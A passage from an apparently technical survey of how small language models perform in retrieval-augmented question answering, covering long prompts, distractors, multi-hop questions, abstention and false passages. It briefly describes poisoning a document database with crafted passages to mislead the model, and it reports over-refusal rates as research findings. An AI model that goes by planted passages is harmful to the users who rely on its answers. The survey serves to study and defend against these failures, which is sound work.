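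It also does not extend to tasks that require weighing the evidence. Hagström and colleagues gave the same models claims, each with a piece of evidence from the web, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. On the cases they classed as gold, Qwen2.5 scored 47.3% at 1.5 billion parameters, 87.8% at 7 billion and 97.9% at 32 billion. The 1.5B model may have chosen "insufficient" too readily, but even so, scores differ much more by model size on this task than on looking up a name or a date.

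By the accuracy formula, a larger model adds little on simple lookups. The short-answer scores of Li and colleagues, with and without the article, can serve as estimates of the formula's two accuracy terms. At a hit rate of 80%, a system with Qwen2.5 3B would then be right 71% of the time and one with the 72B model 76%. Raising only the small system's hit rate, from 80% to 86%, would make the two equally accurate.

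## Answering from many passages at once

In the news-article tests, the prompt held a single article that contained the answer. Real searches return several passages, most of them irrelevant, and some questions need facts from two or three documents. Small models do worse when the prompt is longer, when some of its text looks like the answer but isn't, and most of all when they have to combine facts from different passages.

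### Long prompts

A model's advertised context window does not indicate how well the model uses a long prompt. For the LFM3 release, Liquid AI ran six small models on two long-prompt tests. RULER consists mostly of artificial tasks, such as finding strings hidden in filler text or following a chain of variable assignments, and this version's prompts are about 128,000 tokens long. Artificial Analysis (2025) built AA-LCR from real company reports, legal documents and government consultations. Each of its 100 questions comes with a set of documents averaging 99,000 tokens and must be answered using several of them. People given the same documents typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt.

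| Model | Total parameters | Advertised window (tokens) | RULER 128K | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 128,000 | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 128,000 | 18.8% | 39.3% |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 billion | 128,000 | 38.0% | 49.3% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 256,000 | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 billion | 262,000 | 84.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 billion | 262,000 | 87.1% | 62.0% |

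The window sizes are the makers' figures, from Liquid AI, Alibaba's Qwen team and Google's *Gemma 4*. The exception is MiniCPM5, whose window size comes from *MiniCPM5 2B*, vLLM's guide to running that model.

All six models can nominally take a 128,000-token prompt, but their RULER scores range from 1% to 87%. The three models with 128,000-token windows scored lowest. A RULER prompt fills their entire window, and they would probably do better on shorter prompts. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the places in a prompt that a model favours also shift near the limit. Anyone choosing a model should therefore test it at the prompt length they plan to use.

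Total size does not explain the ranking. LFM3-1.7B beats Gemma 4 E4B on both tests with about a fifth of the parameters. Size seems to matter more within one family. Going from Qwen3.5 4B to 9B adds 2.5 points on RULER, where much of the work is finding text, and 9.3 points on AA-LCR, where the model has to reason about the text. But AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so the 9.3-point difference could be chance.

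Current large models are well ahead of small ones. Kimi K3 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7%, about 27 points above Qwen3.5 9B. Liquid AI does not state which version of the test it ran, so the gap is approximate. Small models have still improved quickly. When the test came out in August 2025, the best model of any size, OpenAI's o3, scored 69.3%, and LG's 32-billion-parameter Exaone 4.0 scored 14.0%.

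A system that sends the model five short passages avoids most of this problem, because its prompts are at most a few thousand tokens long. The long-prompt scores matter to someone who wants to skip the search and paste in a whole manual.

### Irrelevant passages

*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls a retrieved text a distractor if it looks similar to the question but does not help to answer it. When the technician asks about valve DV-14, the bolt instructions for DV-41 are a dangerous distractor because they contain a torque in the right units.

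Small models are easier to distract. *MiniRAG* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a chat in which a landlord sets out some house rules. The researchers asked two models what the rules were and gave them ten passages, a list of 50 names and topics, and a list of 50 relationships between them. GPT-4o-mini found the rules. Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, replied that it did not have enough information. This is a single case, but it agrees with Pandey's finding that the 3B model did worse with mostly irrelevant passages than with no passages.

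Where the right passage appears in the prompt can also matter. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between positions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. Most models did best when the document was first or last and worst when it was in the middle. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3 8B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Averaged over the four languages, the gaps were 8.0, 4.1 and 2.2 points.

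The smaller of these differences may be mostly noise. With 500 questions, each score is uncertain by about two points, so the best and worst of five scores will usually differ by chance. Only the gap for the 1.7B model is clearly larger than chance would produce, and it is still far below the drop of more than 20 points that earlier research found for GPT-3.5 when the right document was in the middle. But the test is easier than real use. The other 19 documents were drawn at random and most had nothing to do with the question, so the test measures the effect of position but very little of the effect of distracting documents.

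*Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) used questions about charts to test models that read images as well as text. As the number of retrieved items grew, accuracy kept falling for evidence in the middle of the list and changed little for evidence at either end, which is a reason to keep the list short. In the tests by Li and colleagues, letting the large DeepSeek models reason at length before answering evened out the differences between positions. Of 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison on small models, and the extra tokens make every answer slower.

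The number of passages to supply depends on the model, because extra passages are likely to lower a small model's reading accuracy more than a large one's. The following figures are invented to show this and, for simplicity, count only questions for which the search found the needed passage.

| Passages supplied | Hit rate | Small model: reading accuracy | Small model: whole system | Large model: reading accuracy | Large model: whole system |
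|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 92% | 55% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 90% | 72% |
| 20 | 92% | 62% | 57% | 86% | 79% |

Adding passages improves overall accuracy only if the hit rate grows by a larger factor than reading accuracy shrinks. Going from 5 passages to 20 multiplies the hit rate by 1.15. It also divides the large model's reading accuracy by 1.05 and the small model's by 1.21, so overall accuracy rises for the large model and falls for the small one. A reranker is especially helpful to a small model because it moves the right passage into a short list. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues against using the same number of passages for every question, because a list that is too short hurts accuracy most on questions that need several documents.

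### Joining facts

A technician who does not know the valve's number might ask, "What torque do the cover bolts need on the valve that feeds the cooling circuit?" Page 12 of the manual shows that DV-14 feeds the cooling circuit, and page 80 lists 45 N·m for its cover bolts. This is a multi-hop question because the answer requires both pages.

The search finds page 12 easily because it mentions the cooling circuit. Page 80 does not mention the circuit, and the question does not mention DV-14, so page 80 looks no more relevant than the bolt instructions for any other valve. If both pages reach the prompt, the model has to take the number DV-14 from the first, find the matching instructions among several similar ones and copy the right torque.

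Errors compound when a question needs more than one page. Suppose the search finds each page 80% of the time, and the small model gets each reading step right 75% of the time and the large model 90%. If the steps are independent, the search finds both pages for 64% of two-page questions. The small model then gets both reading steps right 56% of the time and the large model 81%, so the two systems answer 36% and 52% of these questions correctly. On questions that need a single fact, they would answer 60% and 72% correctly. The small system's accuracy is therefore 83% of the large one's on single-fact questions but 69% on two-page questions, even though each model's accuracy per step is unchanged.

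Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, tested this kind of work directly. They wrote 54 questions in Japanese about fictional companies and products, so that no model could answer from memory, and translated them into English with GPT-5. Each question comes with at least eight passages of about 512 tokens in random order. Some contain the evidence, and the others share the topic or keywords without answering the question. GPT-4.1 marked each answer right or wrong. The benchmark has four main categories:

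- Integration questions require collecting facts from two or three documents, such as the salaries at two firms.
- Reasoning questions require a conclusion that no passage states, by linking documents or by calculation.
- Logic questions require matching different wordings, for example recognising that a ban on electronic devices covers wireless earphones.
- Table questions require reading data in table formats such as HTML or CSV.

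Most questions test two of these skills at once and count in both categories. Another 60 questions test whether models decline to answer when the evidence is missing or unreliable. The table shows English scores. The number of questions in each category, in brackets, is inferred from these scores.

| Model | Integration (12) | Reasoning (23) | Logic (30) | Tables (31) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
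| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 26% | 50% | 32% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 61% | 70% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 61% | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 78% | 87% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 74% | 90% | 84% | 83% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the only small model in the test, does much worse than the rest. In Japanese it averages 26%, against 85% for GPT-5. In English it trails the 70B Llama model by 22 points, though some of that gap may come from the 70B model's newer training. By comparison, the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 differed by only four points when extracting a fact from a news article. The gap between the Llama models is widest for reasoning, at 35 points, and for tables, at 26. For integration they differ by one question out of 12, too few questions to conclude anything.

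The errors that Itai and colleagues describe fit the idea that a model's chance of answering correctly is the product of its chances at each step. One question required a company's rank in 2024 from its rank in 2025 and the number of places it had climbed since. Smaller models found both facts but did not work out the earlier rank. Another question asked which marine-plastics research by the company GreenWave had won official backing. One document states that GreenWave's joint project with Seikai University won a grant. A second document lists the grants in a table where the university's name appears once, in a cell that spans two rows, one for marine plastics and one for marine ecosystems. In the underlying text, the second row does not contain the name. The model has to connect the company to the university, recognize that the name covers both rows, and choose the right one.

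Larger models do not solve every table problem. Nearly all models failed when a table was too long for one passage and its pieces arrived in random order, even though each piece repeated the column headers. Operators can prevent much of this before indexing by filling in merged cells and keeping the pieces of a table together and in order. This probably helps a small model more than a few billion extra parameters would.

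### An index that does part of the joining

Search can also help a weak reader model by following the links between facts. Fan and colleagues designed MiniRAG to do this. The small model has to do little more than spot names and write short descriptions.

1. The program cuts the documents into passages of 1,200 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100.
2. The small model lists the entities in each passage, such as people, places, events and technical terms, and the relationships between them. It also writes a short description of each entity as it appears in the passage.
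3. The program stores the result as a graph, which is a network of nodes and links. Every passage and every entity is a node. Links connect related entities to each other and each entity to the passages it came from.
4. When a question arrives, the small model lists the entities in it and guesses what type of thing the answer is, such as a location. An embedding model finds the closest entities in the graph, which become the starting points, and picks out entities of the guessed type as candidate answers.
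5. The program scores each link between entities by counting the starting points and candidate answers within a few steps of it, and keeps the best links. It then follows paths outward from the starting points and scores each one.
6. It gathers the passages attached to the best paths, ranks them by similarity to the question and gives the top ones to the small model to answer from.

The score of a path in the fifth step is

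path score = similarity × (1 + candidate answers on the path + scores of the best links on the path)

where the similarity is the cosine between the starting point and the matching entity in the question. For the valve question, a path might start at "cooling circuit" with a similarity of 0.9, run through DV-14 and reach one candidate answer along two links that score 3 and 2. Its score is 0.9 × (1 + 1 + 5) = 6.3. A path from a closer match, at 0.95, that meets no candidate and uses none of the best links scores only 0.95. The connections in the graph thus outweigh small differences in similarity, which suits a system whose embedding model is also small.

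Fan and colleagues compared MiniRAG with plain embedding search on a year of chat messages invented by GPT-4 and on news articles with multi-hop questions. Each cell of the table gives the share of correct answers, then the share of wrong ones. Most of the remaining replies were presumably statements that the information was missing.

| Model | Chats, plain search | Chats, MiniRAG | News, plain search | News, MiniRAG |
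|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Edge 1.5B | 43% / 25% | 53% / 26% | 44% / 24% | 51% / 23% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% / 24% | 49% / 26% | 39% / 32% | 49% / 33% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41% / 23% | 53% / 23% | 43% / 31% | 50% / 28% |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 43% / 17% | 51% / 22% | 39% / 31% | 48% / 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% / 19% | 54% / 19% | 54% / 27% | 68% / 19% |

MiniRAG raised the share of questions that each small model answered correctly by 5 to 12 percentage points. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, except for MiniCPM3 on the chats, where it rose by five points. Most of the gain therefore came from questions the models had previously left unanswered. About a quarter of all replies were still wrong, which would be too many for answering questions from a maintenance manual.

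On the news questions, the large model, GPT-4o-mini, gained 15 points from the better index and the small models gained 7 to 9, so the gap between them grew from 9–14 points to 17–21. Part of the wider gap is due to GPT-4o-mini's stronger embedding model. But the result also suggests that small models have trouble combining facts even when the search has retrieved them together.

More ambitious graph systems did worse with small models. GraphRAG, which has the model write summaries of whole clusters of entities, produced no usable answers with any of the four small models. LightRAG, which also relies on descriptions written by the model, beat plain search with GPT-4o-mini but did worse than plain search with every small model. When Fan and colleagues gave MiniRAG an index that relies on such descriptions, the small models' accuracy on the chats dropped by about half, to between 24% and 26%.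 System builders would do well to check first whether the small model can build the index, since a poor graph can give worse results than plain search.

*SmartRAG* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that runs entirely on a phone. A separate, lighter program extracts the entities, so the language model, Qwen3 1.7B, mainly plans the search and writes the answer. The plan splits a question into hops. In the valve example, it would start from the cooling circuit, find the valve that feeds it and then find the torque for that valve's cover bolts. Compared with plain search, the system raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 46% to 50% on MultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions.

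The planner learned from plans for questions in these same two collections, which may have inflated its scores. Jiang and colleagues describe the system as competitive with models up to 18 times larger, but they ran the larger models without any passages, so the comparison mainly shows the value of retrieval. Without passages, Qwen3 32B scored 33% and 32% on the two collections.

### Searching more than once

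The system can also join facts from different passages by searching several times. The model writes a query, reads the results, and then either writes another query or answers. For the valve, it would first search for the valve that feeds the cooling circuit and read that this is DV-14. It would then search for "DV-14 cover bolt torque", and keyword search would find page 80 because the query contains the part number. Each reading step requires extracting only one fact, which small models do well. The hard part is choosing the next query and deciding when to stop.

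*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests answering from many passages with questions whose evidence is very hard to find in one search of its fixed document collection. With the whole question as the query, BM25 returned 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results. The best of the five methods tested, an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, returned 14.5% in its top five and 47.7% in its top 100. A system that searches once would fail on most of these questions. Agents need many attempts, and in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) they could call the model up to 100 times per question.

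Liquid AI ran six small models on a subset of BrowseComp-Plus using OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools in a loop. Qwen3.5 9B answered 38.0% of the questions correctly and LFM3-1.7B 37.0%, followed by LFM2.5-2.6B (26.3%), Qwen3.5 4B (24.7%), Gemma 4 E4B (21.0%) and MiniCPM5 2B (16.8%). LFM2.5-2.6B narrowly beat Qwen3.5 4B, even though it scored about 1% on RULER and Qwen3.5 4B scored 85%. Repeated search draws on different skills from reading one very long prompt. Training may matter most, since Liquid AI trained its own LFM models to work inside programs such as OpenClaw. A model without that training might do better in a different program.

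Liquid AI did not publish any large model's score on this subset, so the gap to the best current models is unknown. Those models lead by about 27 points on AA-LCR, which also requires combining information from several documents, but that is only a rough guide.

The search loop keeps every result in the prompt, so after a few dozen searches the model has the long, cluttered input that the method was meant to avoid. The agents in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* could replace their history with a summary once the history filled 30% of the context window. Summarizing is risky with a small model, because any detail it leaves out, such as a part number, is unavailable to every later step.

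A larger model can also do the planning. In *FutureMind* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a large model analyses each question and writes search guidance for a smaller one. The guidance recommends starting with the broadest condition, starting with the most selective one, or searching for each condition separately and keeping what satisfies them all. In tests on four sets of multi-hop questions, the smaller models gained most. Yang and colleagues also found that a plan too elaborate for the small model broke its chain of reasoning and added noise, so the strongest planner is not always the best one. If the large model runs on someone else's server, the question also leaves the user's device.

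### What newer small models have changed

Small models have made the clearest progress in handling long inputs. In one generation, Liquid AI's models went from 1% to 66% on RULER and from 6% to 53% on AA-LCR, with 35% fewer parameters. Liquid AI changed the architecture, training data and window size together, so it is hard to tell what caused the gains. The effect of a passage's position in the input has also shrunk, to about seven points in English for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

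There is less evidence of progress on joining facts and reading tables. The only small model with LIT-RAGBench scores dates from 2024, and the small models of late 2026 would probably do better. But Qwen3 1.7B, from 2025, still got half of the MultiHopQA questions wrong with a planned search, and the best small model on AA-LCR misses 38% of the questions. For a question that needs two or more documents, a small model is safest when the system breaks the question into single lookups. If the system can't do that, a larger model is worth its cost.

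## When the passage is missing or wrong

Most of the tests so far gave the model passages that contained a true answer, which a real search cannot guarantee. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, point out that a semantic search always returns its top passages, even when the collection does not contain the answer. The search also ranks passages by relevance, regardless of whether they are true.

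The technician who asks for the torque of the cover bolts on valve DV-14 could run into three problems. First, the manual may not give the torque, or the search may miss the page that does. The system should then abstain by reporting that it found no torque for DV-14, and it could search again with other words or refer the technician to a colleague. Second, a passage may give the wrong torque because of a typing error, an outdated revision or deliberate tampering. The system should not pass that number on, but it can rarely detect the error from the text alone. Third, a passage may contradict what the model learned in training. A well-kept service manual should then override the model, but an unknown web page should not, and the system should report the disagreement.

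A false passage contradicts the model only if the model knows the right answer, which is unlikely for this torque.

### How passages make models less cautious

Research on this question began with large models. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard examples. They could then compare how models behave with and without sufficient passages.

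Adding passages raised the share of correct answers but also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the prompt, even text without the answer, may make a model more confident.

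The smallest model in the study's main comparison, Gemma 2, had 27 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about small models. A side experiment included Mistral 7B. When it received passages, its abstention rate fell from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, but rose slightly on HotpotQA, from 7.6% to 9.2%.

Joren and colleagues also found that a system that abstains whenever the passages are insufficient would lose correct answers. The large models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and for others the model filled a gap in the passages with information from its training. Losing them matters for general-knowledge questions but hardly at all for questions about a private manual.

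### When no passage has the answer

Setiawan built GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that tests small models separately on missing and misleading evidence. Each model answers the same question four times, each time with a different set of five passages.

| Condition | What the five passages are | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Gold passages, repeated to fill the five places | Answer |
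| Degraded | Three places with gold passages, two with passages that lack the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One gold passage with the answer changed to a wrong one, four passages that lack the answer | Abstain |

The models were again Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each had to begin its reply by choosing between "answer" and "abstain" in a fixed field. When instructed to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in the missing condition on either Natural Questions or HotpotQA. Without that instruction, each model answered less than 4% on both datasets, except Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%.

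These figures cover the 532 questions for which Setiawan could also make a misleading version. They suggest that small models handle missing evidence almost perfectly, but the same Llama 3.1 8B did worse in other tests. Itai and colleagues gave it 60 questions that it should have declined to answer, 54 of them with no relevant passage. It failed to decline 17% in English and 40% in Japanese.

The prompt strongly affected how often models made unsupported claims when the material was incomplete. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested three-part questions, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, which English score the applicant needs and whether a 70% average is enough. In most of the 30 cases, the reference material covered only some of the parts. When the prompt merely supplied the material, Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims about 90% of the uncovered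 parts, and the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 71%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to say which parts it did not cover reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. With this instruction, Llama left 7% of the covered parts unanswered, while Haiku answered them all.

Setiawan's baseline prompt told the models to use only the passages, and the reply format included an option to abstain. That probably explains why Llama did so well there without further guidance. Mohammadi's study is a pilot in which one author wrote the cases and another model judged the answers, but the drop from 90% to 6% is too large for the marking to explain.

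Evidence that almost answers the question is harder to reject. Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. In the insufficient cases, one needed passage was absent or replaced by a related one, or a passage covered the question's subject but did not contain the answer. For example, a question might ask when the director of *Parasite* was born, with passages that name the director but give no birth year. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The table shows ten of the models, and the last column is the difference between the other two.

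| Model | Answered, insufficient evidence | Answered, sufficient evidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.7% | 70.3% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.7% | 87.3% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.3% | 86.7% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 84.0% | 28.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 92.3% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3% | 88.7% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 73.0% | 32.3 |
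| Phi-4 14B | 40.0% | 81.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 88.3% | 39.6 |

Every model answered at least 40% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3 0.6B answered fewer of these than Qwen3 8B, but it also declined 30% of the questions it could have answered. The difference between the columns shows how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart. Among the Qwen3 models, this difference grows from 17 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 40 at 32 billion, but even the largest model is far from reliable.

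Setiawan's missing-passage condition was easier because it removed every gold passage, while Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place. The fixed "answer" or "abstain" field may also have made Setiawan's models more careful, but nobody has measured the two effects separately. In practice, retrieval probably returns a partly relevant passage more often than it fails completely, since a decent search for DV-14 will usually find something about the valve. Small models fail on this kind of passage, such as a page that explains how to remove the valve's cover but gives no torque.

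### Declining too often

An instruction to abstain also makes models decline questions they would have answered correctly. In Setiawan's supportive condition, the instruction lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Across the three models, 378 answers became abstentions. By exact match, 205 of these answers were wrong and 173 were right. The 173 are about 11% of all the correct answers the models gave without the instruction. Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the three, accounts for about three quarters of the drop in questions answered.

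Itai and colleagues measured how often models declined to answer 54 questions whose passages contained the evidence. Averaged over Japanese and English, Llama 3.1 8B declined 21.3% of them. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9%, and the other 13 models declined between 2.8% and 15.7%. Small size is therefore not the only cause of needless refusals.

The two models differ more on the questions they should decline, of which Claude declined 96% and Llama 72%. Claude seems to answer only when the evidence is strong, whereas Llama often fails to detect whether it has the evidence. Itai and colleagues likewise attribute smaller models' needless abstentions to weak reasoning. The comparison is rough, though, because Claude declined 37% of the answerable questions in English but only 15% in Japanese. In English alone, the two models separate answerable from unanswerable questions about equally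 well.

Other large models also struggle with this balance. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced six kinds of flaw into answerable questions and their passages, including contradictions, missing facts and false premises. A model had to decline and name the right kind of flaw. The highest success rate on the flawed questions was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the flawed single-document questions, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also reports that leading models, including those trained to reason at length, are poor at abstaining in most situations.

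Muhamed and colleagues found no improvement with model size, unlike the Qwen3 trend above. Their stricter marking may explain this, since naming the flaw is a different skill from noticing that something is wrong. Anyone choosing a small model should test it on both answerable and unanswerable questions from the collection it will search, because a model that declines everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

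### When a passage states a false answer

Setiawan made misleading passages by replacing the correct answer in a gold passage with a wrong one of the same type, swapping names for other names and shifting years by 10 to 30. For example, the date of Mount Etna's last eruption changed from 16 March 2017 to 16 March 1997. This worked cleanly for 202 of the 500 Natural Questions items and 330 of the 500 HotpotQA items. Some replacements were clumsy, such as a brewery in place of the Dutch Empire as an opponent of Indonesia. But in a manual check of 200 altered passages, only 13% were broken in this way, and leaving them out did not change the outcome.

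Setiawan compared five policies:

- **No guidance.** The prompt tells the model to use only the passages.
- **Instruction.** The prompt adds that the model should abstain if they do not contain enough information.
- **Reasoning.** The model first analyses step by step whether the information is enough.
- **Conflict check.** The model answers once under the instruction and once without any passages, and the program compares the two answers.
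- **Contradiction check.** The model again answers twice, but a separate program tests whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

The table averages the results over the three models and both question collections. The last column counts only questions that the model answered correctly from supportive passages under the instruction, so the loss for that policy is zero by definition.

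| Policy | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, supportive passages | Correct answers withheld, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Under the instruction, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing but 41.6% of the same questions when the passage was altered. Across all five policies, they gave 2,350 answers when the passage was altered. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 36.2% were other answers that did not match the reference, and 4.3% were right.

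The 41.6% average combines very different results from two question collections. When the passage had been altered, the models answered 63% of the questions from Natural Questions, which mostly ask for a single fact, and 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a changed name disrupts the chain of facts in HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, so the model detects the inconsistency.

The test's design suggests a simpler reason. A HotpotQA question needs two passages, but the misleading prompt contains only the altered one and four that lack the answer. A model may abstain because half of the evidence is missing, as the instruction asks it to. If so, the HotpotQA result is weak evidence of resistance to false statements, and 63% is the better estimate for a lookup such as the technician's. Llama and Qwen answered more than 70% of the altered Natural Questions items. Phi-4-mini answered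 43%, but it also abstained most often when given good passages.

The instruction fails because it only has the model check whether the passages contain enough information. An altered passage passes that test because it names the right subject, is fluent, and supplies an answer of the right type. Joren and colleagues deliberately allowed a sufficient passage to contain a wrong answer, because a working system has no reference answer to check against. Reasoning at length only repeats the same test more carefully, which explains why it lowers the rate by less than four points. To check whether a passage is true, the model needs something outside the passage to compare it with.

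The conflict check compares the answer from the passages with the model's answer from memory. If the model has no answer from memory, or gives a confidence below 50 out of 100, the program keeps the answer from the passages. It also keeps that answer if the wording of the two largely agrees. If they conflict, it abstains. This cuts the rate of answering from misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also withholds about half of the model's correct answers.

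Small models know too little to check a passage against their own memory. The three models rarely got these questions right without passages, yet their answers from memory had an average stated confidence of about 91 out of 100. When a small model's memory conflicts with a passage, the passage is usually right.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions retrieve a false passage and that the model answers half of the other 950 correctly. Compared with the instruction alone, the conflict check would prevent about 14 answers based on false passages but withhold about 237 correct answers. The check could be worthwhile only if false passages were very common or a single wrong answer were extremely harmful.

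The contradiction check withholds fewer correct answers because it does not require the two answers to match in wording, but it also depends on the model's memory. Setiawan tested this with Llama on Natural Questions by replacing the answer from memory with the correct one. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and Llama still answered only 6.9% of the misleading questions. A real system would not have the correct answer, but the experiment shows that the comparison works when its reference is reliable.

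### When the passage contradicts the model

In another test, Or replaced the true answer in the passages with an invented name and gave these passages to the four models from the reading test. The scores again show how often the original answer passed Or's lenient probability threshold of 0.05. The last column of the table is the second score divided by the first, a rough measure of how much of its earlier knowledge each model kept.

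| Model | Original answer above threshold, no passage | Original answer above threshold, false passage | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 34.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.9% | 33.1% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.9% | 42.5% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 47.1% | 76% |

The larger models kept their own answer more often, and not only because they started with more knowledge. Keeping it was correct here, since the original answer was true and the passage was false. But Or treats overriding the documents as a weakness of large models and following them as an advantage of small ones. Keeping the original answer would be a fault if the passage contained a correction.

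As in the reading test, Or's figures do not show what the models would have written, because an original answer can pass the threshold and still be far less probable than the invented name. Setiawan examined written answers and found that the small models overrode the altered passage with the right answer in only 4.3% of replies. The two studies used different questions, passages and prompts, but the gap suggests that small models follow a false passage much more often than Or's table implies. Or also concedes that large models may recognise randomly generated names as out of place. A realistic error, such as 54 N·m instead of 45 N·m, would not give them that clue.

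The owner of a private collection usually wants the model to follow the passage. If the manufacturer lowers the value from 54 to 45 N·m, a model that follows the new manual over older text in its training data gives the right answer. If the model relied on its training data instead, updating the documents would not correct its answers.

The same tendency to follow the retrieved passage is dangerous when the collection contains errors. If the old manual stays in the index, its page on DV-14 is as relevant and fluent as the new one, and a small model that receives only the old page will probably answer 54 N·m. An attacker can exploit this. Setiawan cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which attacks that added five crafted passages per question to the document database succeeded more than 90% of the time on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

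Passages from the open web can contain errors even when nobody has tampered with them. Setiawan also cites an estimate by Liu and colleagues that about 25% of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. A conflict is a sign that something is wrong, but many models miss it. LIT-RAGBench has only three questions with contradictory documents, too few to rank the models. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the conflict in all three, while many other models relied on one document and never compared it with the rest. Telling a model to be sceptical of its passages helps capable models, according to a study by Su and colleagues that Setiawan cites, but it is not a dependable remedy because the benefit depends on how well the model reasons.

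It is therefore safest to keep bad passages out of a small model's prompt. The owner of a maintained collection can delete superseded revisions, restrict who may add documents, and store a revision date with every passage so that the search program can discard old pages. Showing the date and page number beside the answer lets the technician catch any old pages the program missed.

Web search needs a different approach because no single owner controls the documents. The system can answer only when two independent sources agree, and otherwise report both values. Setiawan suggests testing agreement across passages or a second, independent search, but leaves this to future work. Independence matters more than the number of passages, since five copies planted by the same attacker would all agree.

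## Statements the documents do not support

A model can add statements that no passage contains, so its answer may be unreliable even when every passage in the prompt is true. A technician who asks for the torque of the cover bolts on valve DV-14 may get the right value, 45 N·m, from the right page, followed by invented advice to oil the threads. A test that checks only for "45 N·m" would mark this answer correct. Faithfulness measures how well the passages support the whole answer, including the advice.

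### Support and truth

A statement can be true without support from the passages, or false despite having it. Suppose the right torque is 45 N·m, and the manufacturer recommends tightening the bolts crosswise with dry threads. If the passages give only the torque, an answer that adds the crosswise order is true but unsupported. If the passages give the wrong torque, an answer that repeats it is supported but false.

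| Statement in the answer | Retrieved passage | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the bolts to 45 N·m. | Current manual, 45 N·m | Yes | Yes |
| Tighten the bolts to 54 N·m. | Superseded manual, 54 N·m | Yes | No |
| Tighten the bolts crosswise. | Gives only the torque | No | Yes |
| Oil the threads first. | Gives only the torque | No | No |

The figure of 54 N·m passes a faithfulness measure because the error is in the documents. The advice to work crosswise fails it, although the advice is good. The advice about oil is harmful, because oil makes the same torque stretch the bolts further. Neither piece of advice is on the cited page, so the technician cannot tell which one is good.

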